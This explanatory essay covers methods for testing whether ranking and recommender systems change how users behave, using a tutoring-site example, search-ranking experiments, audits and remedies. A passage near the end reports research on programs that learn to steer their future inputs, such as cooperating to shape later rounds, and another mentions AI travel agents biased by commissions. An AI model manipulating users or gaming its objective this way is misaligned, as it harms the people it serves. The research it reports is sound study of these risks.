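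A tutor could raise her ranking by answering sooner, setting up an automatic reply, or sending one line in answer to a question that deserves a page. Only the first helps families. *Platform Adaptation Under Governance Interventions* (Shu and Wei, 2026) recommends listing such responses for every affected group, and asking where people will turn if a rule closes one route but leaves a similar one open. On 72 public cases, this method scored 0.84 on average, compared with 0.67 for an ordinary risk register. The method still seems a sensible checklist, but the scores are weak evidence that it predicts what people will do, because the scoring rewards an analyst for covering the same kinds of response that the method lists.

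To find out whether tutors can see the rule, the reviewer can ask some of them what affects their ranking and compare their answers with the formula. A tutor's cost of leaving is roughly the income she would lose while building up reviews elsewhere.

Some services let users opt out in their settings, and the reviewer should check how hard that option is to find. *The Privacy Placebo* (2026) does this for consent screens. A script opens each screen at fixed desktop and phone sizes, follows the same steps each time, and records when a meaningful alternative first becomes visible and usable.

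Even an easy exit may not undo what has already happened. *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025) models opinions on a scale from −1 (against) to +1 (in favor). If a user clicks on everything her feed recommends, her opinion settles at

$$\eta\, x_0 + (1-\eta)\, u_0$$

where $x_0$ is her original opinion, $u_0$ is the opinion in the recommended posts, and $\eta$ is how strongly her original opinion holds her. With $\eta$ = 0.4, someone firmly against an idea whose feed is entirely in favor ends up at 0.4 × (−1) + 0.6 × 1 = 0.2, slightly in favor. If she gradually cuts back on the feed, she drifts all the way back to −1.

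In the model, leaving would completely undo the effect on users' opinions, but only because the model assumes everyone has a permanent original opinion to return to. On X, switching the algorithm off for seven weeks didn't measurably change people's opinions. A reviewer should therefore test both whether people can leave and what happens to them after they do.

### Holdouts, and switching on as well as off

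The simplest way to measure a change is a holdout. The tutoring site could keep a random tenth of its tutors on the old ranking and compare how much each group works in the evening. But the tutors compete. If most of them answer within minutes, families come to expect it, and tutors in the holdout may have to speed up too. The two groups would then look alike even though the new ranking had changed how much both work in the evening.

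The site can reduce this problem by assigning whole towns to one ranking or the other, since tutors mostly compete within a town. A similar design might show how a feed changes what political parties write, if there are enough separate regions to compare.

Companies often create a holdout by taking a feature away from people who already have it. Given the X results, a good experiment should also turn the feature on for people who have never had it, and include comparison groups for whom it stays on or stays off. New users are especially useful because the feature hasn't yet influenced them.

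Even a good holdout doesn't by itself distinguish learning what users want from steering them. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a live video recommender in which one technical correction raised watch time by 0.85%. The engineers designed the system on the premise that today's recommendation affects what a user wants tomorrow, but their test didn't separate that effect from the effect of choosing better videos.

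They could have separated the two by showing both groups the same videos after the test. If the people who had used the new version still watched more, it had probably changed them. If the difference disappeared at once, the gain had come from the choice of videos. (Both groups would need an identical list, because an algorithm that uses each person's viewing history would go on treating them differently.)

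### How many people a test needs

A rule of thumb gives the number of people $n$ that each group needs:

$$n \approx \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{d^2} \approx \frac{16}{d^2}$$

Here $d$ is the size of the effect in standard deviations. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% when there is no effect, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one. Detecting an effect of 0.1 standard deviations therefore takes about 16 / 0.1² = 1,600 people per group, or 3,200 in all. Halving the effect quadruples the number of people required. Detecting an effect as small as the covert chatbot's 0.034 would take nearly 14,000 people per group.

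Testing whole towns takes more tutors because those in the same town tend to behave alike. If each town has 50 tutors and the correlation between them is 0.05, the site needs 1 + 49 × 0.05 = 3.45 times as many, or about 5,500 tutors (110 towns) in each group. It can use fewer if it knows how much evening work each tutor did before the test, because it can then adjust for existing differences.

Outside researchers have to recruit these people themselves. For *Market or Markets?* (2024), a study of Google's share of searches, YouGov contacted a nationally representative sample of 2,000 Americans, and 926 of them completed a survey and installed a browser extension. At that rate, recruiting 3,200 participants would take about 6,900 invitations, which would be expensive but possible for a regulator. The people who installed the extension were slightly more likely than the others to trust Google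 and use it daily, so even a well-chosen sample can end up with too many of a company's regular users.

An average can hide a large effect on a few people. Suppose 5% of tutors start working 10 more hours a month in the evening, and the rest don't change. The average rises by half an hour, the same as if every tutor worked an extra 30 minutes. If the standard deviation is 5 hours, that is an effect of 0.1 standard deviations.

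The reviewer can distinguish these cases by counting the tutors who work more than some high number of evenings. If their share rises from 2% to 7%, she needs only about 275 tutors per group by the rule of thumb to detect the change, compared with 1,600 to detect the change in the average. She could also look separately at tutors who earn most of their income on the site. But she should choose the limit and the subgroups in advance, because checking 20 subgroups will produce about one "significant" effect by luck even if the ranking does nothing.

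### Measuring search from outside

Companies hold most of the data and can refuse to run a test, but outsiders can sometimes run their own. Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, measured how far a search engine can redirect people's clicks. Their question came from an antitrust case in which the European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion in 2017 for demoting rival price-comparison services while giving its own a prominent box. The EU's Court of Justice upheld the decision in 2024.

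The researchers built a browser extension called Powermeter. Whenever a participant searched on Google or Bing, it hid the page for about 40 milliseconds, chose an arrangement at random and then displayed the results. It sometimes left the page unchanged, and sometimes swapped two of the top three ordinary results or hid the ads and shopping boxes. It never added anything, and it recorded where people clicked but not what they searched for. An earlier experiment on Bing, part of the Commission's investigation, had ended after a week because users reacted to the poorer results, so the researchers kept their changes small.

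Between September 2023 and January 2024, 85 people made 56,971 clicks, nearly all of them on Google. Moving the top result down one place cut its share of clicks from 43% to 24%. By the rule of thumb, about 100 searches per arrangement would be enough to detect an effect that large, if each search were independent of the others.

| Change to the page | Clicks lost by the top result |
|---|---|
| Swapping it with the second result | 44% |
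| Adding a shopping box | 23% |
| Adding ads and a shopping box | 44% |
| Adding a shopping box and swapping | 53% |
| Adding ads and a shopping box, and swapping | 66% |

(The last four rows cover only searches where Google normally shows a shopping box, about 3% of the total. The researchers worked out the effect of adding ads and boxes by hiding them for some searches.)

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues illustrate what this could mean for a business with a hypothetical shopping site that gets 80% of its referrals from Google, 70% of them while it ranks first or second. If a demotion reduces those referrals by four-fifths of the largest measured loss, which was 66%, Google can redirect about 30% of the site's traffic (0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.66).

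In every arrangement, the result placed first got the most clicks on average. A company that looked only at its click logs could therefore find support for several different rankings. Google's order wasn't arbitrary, though, because its original top result got more clicks in first place than the other results did when they were moved there.

The researchers had contacted the participants personally, so the exact percentages may not apply to everyone. The study is strong evidence that Google has power over clicks, but it doesn't show normative power over the people searching, who lose little by scrolling down. The shopping sites have far more reason to adapt to Google's ranking, but the experiment didn't track whether they changed their prices or pages.

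Piccardi and colleagues used an extension in much the same way to rerank posts on X, and *Reranking Social Media Feeds* (2024) is a practical guide to such experiments. But extensions generally can't rerank posts inside phone apps, so these experiments miss much of what people do on social media.

### Bots, near-ties and outside shocks

Regulators can also audit a feed with accounts they control. *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026) describes the usual steps. Auditors choose a question, write scenarios for imaginary users, have bots or people act them out, record what the platform shows them and look for patterns. This can show what a feed recommends to a 14-year-old who watches dieting videos, but not how the 14-year-old responds to those recommendations, because the test accounts follow a script.

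A chat assistant is easier to test in one respect, because a researcher can repeat the same request and change a single detail. *TourMart* (2026) uses paired runs to isolate how much commissions steer AI travel agents' advice. It checks separately for refusals and garbled output so that these failures aren't mistaken for bias.

Sometimes a company's routine decisions create a natural experiment. In search advertising, a score determines which ad appears first. When two ads have nearly equal scores, which one gets the top position is close to chance, so comparing such pairs isolates the effect of position. Hardt and colleagues use a 2015 study of this kind, in which the top position added 0.0048 clicks per showing, an increase of about 21% over the average for the second position. To turn this into a lower bound on a company's power over everyone, they must assume that the ads one person sees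 don't affect what another person clicks. This is reasonable for most ads but much less so for videos that friends send each other.

Ordinary records are harder to use, because a recommender bases its choices on what people have already done. Someone who gets many videos about cryptocurrency has usually been watching them, and there may be nobody with the same history but different recommendations to compare them with. *Causal Inference out of Control* (Cheng, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) proposes using outside events to get around this, such as a rise in the price of Bitcoin that sends viewers to cryptocurrency videos whatever the platform recommends.

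Suppose two viewers each watched three hours of cryptocurrency videos last week, but only one had also watched heavily the week before, because of news about Bitcoin. If the platform's recommendations still reflect that earlier week, they now include more cryptocurrency videos for her than for the other viewer. A difference in what the two watch next can then show the effect of the recommendations.

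In the paper's model, outside shocks in two successive periods are enough to identify the effect, but a single shock generally isn't. The platform must also respond to the shocks. The method assumes that people's viewing depends only on the recent past, which is the hardest assumption to accept. If an interest in cryptocurrency lasts for months, the method will attribute some of that interest to the recommendations. A randomized experiment is better evidence when one is possible.

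### Software that gains by changing people

The methods so far measure a change after it has happened. Some computer scientists have tried to find out beforehand whether a program would learn to profit from changing its users.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) proposed what they described as the first published tests for this in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. Auto-induced distributional shift happens when a program changes the data it will later receive, for example by driving away users whose clicks are hard to predict. In one test, a program has to predict two random numbers that each average zero, so its best prediction for both is zero. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other becomes easier to predict next time. A program fails if it learns to make a bad prediction now to make later ones easier.

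Another test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which a program plays against its own previous move. Defecting always earns half a point more in the current round but loses a full point in the next. The engineers want a program that maximizes reward in the current round only, so it should defect. If it learns to cooperate, it is giving up reward now to improve its future situation, which is the behavior they want to avoid.

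Programs with ordinary training nearly always passed both tests. Many failed under population-based training, which runs several copies of a program and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. Each copy still learned only from its immediate results, but copies that happened to improve their own future results were less likely to be replaced.

The proposed remedy, context swapping, moves the copies between environments so that none benefits from its own earlier influence. It greatly reduced failures in both tests but did not work well in the simulated news service, where population-based training improved accuracy and also changed readers' interests faster.

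These problems were deliberately tiny, so they don't show how often commercial systems behave this way, but they do suggest that a company can't rule out steering just because each of its models optimizes only for the short term. Choosing the winner of a long A/B test resembles population-based training, since a version can win by changing the people assigned to it. The company could adapt context swapping by reassigning users to different versions every day, but it would then need a separate, stable holdout to detect lasting effects. Judging by the simulated news service, reshuffling may still not be enough.

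### Penalties for changing preferences

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, went further and tried to predict how a new recommender would change people's preferences before anyone used it. They trained a model on records of what users had seen and chosen, then simulated the same users under the new recommender. They compared the result with "safe shifts," changes they were willing to trust, such as those that would occur if the recommendations were random. Their measure of the gap is

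$$D = \sum_t \mathbb{E}\big[\hat r_t(u_t^{\pi}) - \hat r_t(u_t^{\text{safe}})\big]$$

where $\hat r_t$ is the value to a user of the item she picks at time $t$ from the recommender's suggestions, $u_t^{\pi}$ is the set of preferences she develops under that recommender, and $u_t^{\text{safe}}$ is the set she would have had under a safe shift.

Suppose that after a month of political videos, a viewer values each one at 0.9, but would have valued it at 0.5 after a month of random recommendations. The gap is 0.4. Another recommender shows her cooking videos that she values at 0.7 and would have valued at 0.65 after random recommendations, so the gap is 0.05. A company that maximized engagement would choose politics. If it subtracted the gap, it would choose cooking, which would score 0.65 to politics' 0.5. Subtracting the whole gap means judging the videos by the preferences she would have had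 without the recommender's influence.

In the simulations, recommenders that optimized for long-term engagement pushed users' preferences toward one spot. Adding the penalty reduced this, and the recommenders still generated engagement. But the simulated users' preferences changed according to a formula from earlier research. Carroll and colleagues noted in 2022 that nobody had measured how much recommenders manipulate preferences in practice. The field experiments on X have since measured some effects on opinions and feelings, but the penalty still needs to be tested on real people.

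Random recommendations aren't neutral. If most of a site's videos are about politics, choosing at random will show people a lot of politics. Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue in *Constructive Alignment* that people form preferences through experience, tools and other people, so no system that organizes their choices can be neutral. Asking people what they want can also change what they want. Someone can have several preferences at once, such as an urge to keep scrolling and a wish to be a person who reads books. A penalty that protected only the urge might count helping that person stop scrolling as harm.

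The most useful claims don't require a neutral baseline. Nobody can say how tutors would behave without any influence, but the site can find out whether they work more evenings under the new ranking than under the old one. A reviewer can also try several baselines, such as the old ranking, a random order and no ranking. A conclusion that holds for all of them is much more convincing than one that depends on a single baseline.

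Not every change in preferences is bad. A documentary, for example, may change someone's mind with good evidence. Krueger and colleagues distinguish removing a program's incentive to change people from giving it an incentive to keep them the same. They often prefer the first because it still lets people change their minds for good reasons.

### What the metric leaves out

Bookings and reply times don't show whether a tutor is exhausted or whether her pupils learn anything. *Architectural Wisdom* (Chang, 2026), a position paper, proposes asking of any objective how far ahead it counts consequences, whose welfare it includes, and which losses people couldn't undo. For the tutoring site, this suggests tracking exam results, how many tutors quit, and how families with complicated requests are treated. The reviewer should choose these measures before seeing the results and take at least some of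 them from outside the site's logs.

She can now apply the four conditions for governance. The ranking governs the tutors if they need the site for their income, they can't easily leave, large numbers of them have changed how they spend their evenings, and no one with authority set the standard.

No measurement can settle whether the change is acceptable. Suppose tutors work four more evening hours a month, and families find a tutor a day sooner. An experiment can establish both facts, but not whether the shorter wait is worth the extra hours. Tutors and families may disagree about that, and the company is a poor judge between them because it earns a commission from both.

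*All Eyes on the Ranker* (2026) describes workshops in which ordinary users audited a search ranking by their own standards, such as transparency and fairness. Similar workshops could reveal harms the site's engineers hadn't thought to measure. But a few volunteers have no more authority than the engineers to set working hours for everyone else. It would be better to hold a vote among tutors or reach an agreement with an association that represents them, and to consult families as well. If the rule affects most of a profession, there is a good argument for leaving the decision to a legislature. Measurement helps any of these bodies see what they are deciding and who will be worse off.

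### Choosing a remedy

| Remedy | On the tutoring site | Works best when | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighting | Reply speed counts half as much | The behavior is useful but the reward is too large | Tutors still gain by answering sooner |
| Cap | All replies within 24 hours count the same | The behavior is useful up to a point | The limit becomes a deadline |
| Asking users | Families say after a few lessons what mattered to them | The proxy misses what people care about | Tutors may start working for good answers |
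| Real alternatives | Tutors can take their reviews to another site | The company's power comes from the cost of leaving | Rival sites may use the same rule |
| Barring a behavior | Reply speed can't affect the ranking | People can't change the behavior, or shouldn't have to | Another measure may take its place |

Reweighting is the easiest remedy to try. In the b/c model from the Kenyan experiment, halving the reward halves the change in behavior, so four extra evening hours would become two. However, the company has to reweight the reward that is driving the behavior. Facebook cut the weight on angry reactions to zero but kept the much larger reward for comments.

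With a cap, a tutor who checks her messages once a day loses nothing by ignoring her phone at dinner. Families still get an answer within a day, which is probably what most of them need. A cap looks like the best remedy for reply speed, but it would suit hard braking less well because an insurer can't easily say how few hard brakes are few enough.

A company can ask users what they value instead of guessing, though they may ask for feeds with fewer opposing views, as some did on Twitter. It can also add its own standard. Wu and Zhao (2025), in *Beyond Likes*, had a language model rate comments from 0 to 10 using principles from positive psychology, such as respect and constructiveness. When people choosing between comments saw these ratings alongside likes, they picked the higher-rated comment 68.5% of the time, compared with 50.9% when they saw only likes. This is good evidence that a visible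 rating can counteract popularity, at least in a short task. But the rating steers people toward a different standard, which someone still has to justify.

Giving tutors an alternative reduces the site's power without anyone having to choose the right ranking. It takes longer than changing a weight in the ranking, and it helps little if every site rewards instant replies. Regulators could require sites to let tutors take their reviews to other sites, but each site would still need enough families to be worth joining.

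Barring the use of a behavior is the clearest remedy, and the best one for the nurse who drives home at 2 a.m., but the result needs checking. If the tutoring site removes reply speed but keeps "last active," tutors who are always online will still rank higher. The reviewer should test whether the new ranking still favors quick responders, not just whether reply speed was removed from the formula.

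### Testing again

The European Commission's investigators had good reason to keep their TikTok tests secret, because a platform that knows how it will be scored can pass without reducing harm. *Gaming the Metric, Not the Harm* (2026) models a platform that knows an auditor's scoring rule and pass mark and earns as much as it can while still passing. It might reword a hateful post or change its caption so that the post scores better but remains just as harmful. The tutoring site could do something similar if a regulator counted the messages that tutors receive after 9 p.m. It could hold those messages until 7 a.m. and reward whoever answered first, which would improve the regulator's figure but move the disruption to the tutors' mornings.

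An auditor can make this harder by using several measures, changing some of them without notice and asking tutors directly about their working hours. She should still say publicly what harm she is trying to prevent, since it isn't fair to expect a company to avoid a harm that nobody has named.

The site should repeat the review whenever it changes the objective, a major weight or the group of people the ranking affects. It should also measure again a few months after each change. Tutors need time to work out a new rule, so a test in the first week may mostly record habits they learned under the old one.
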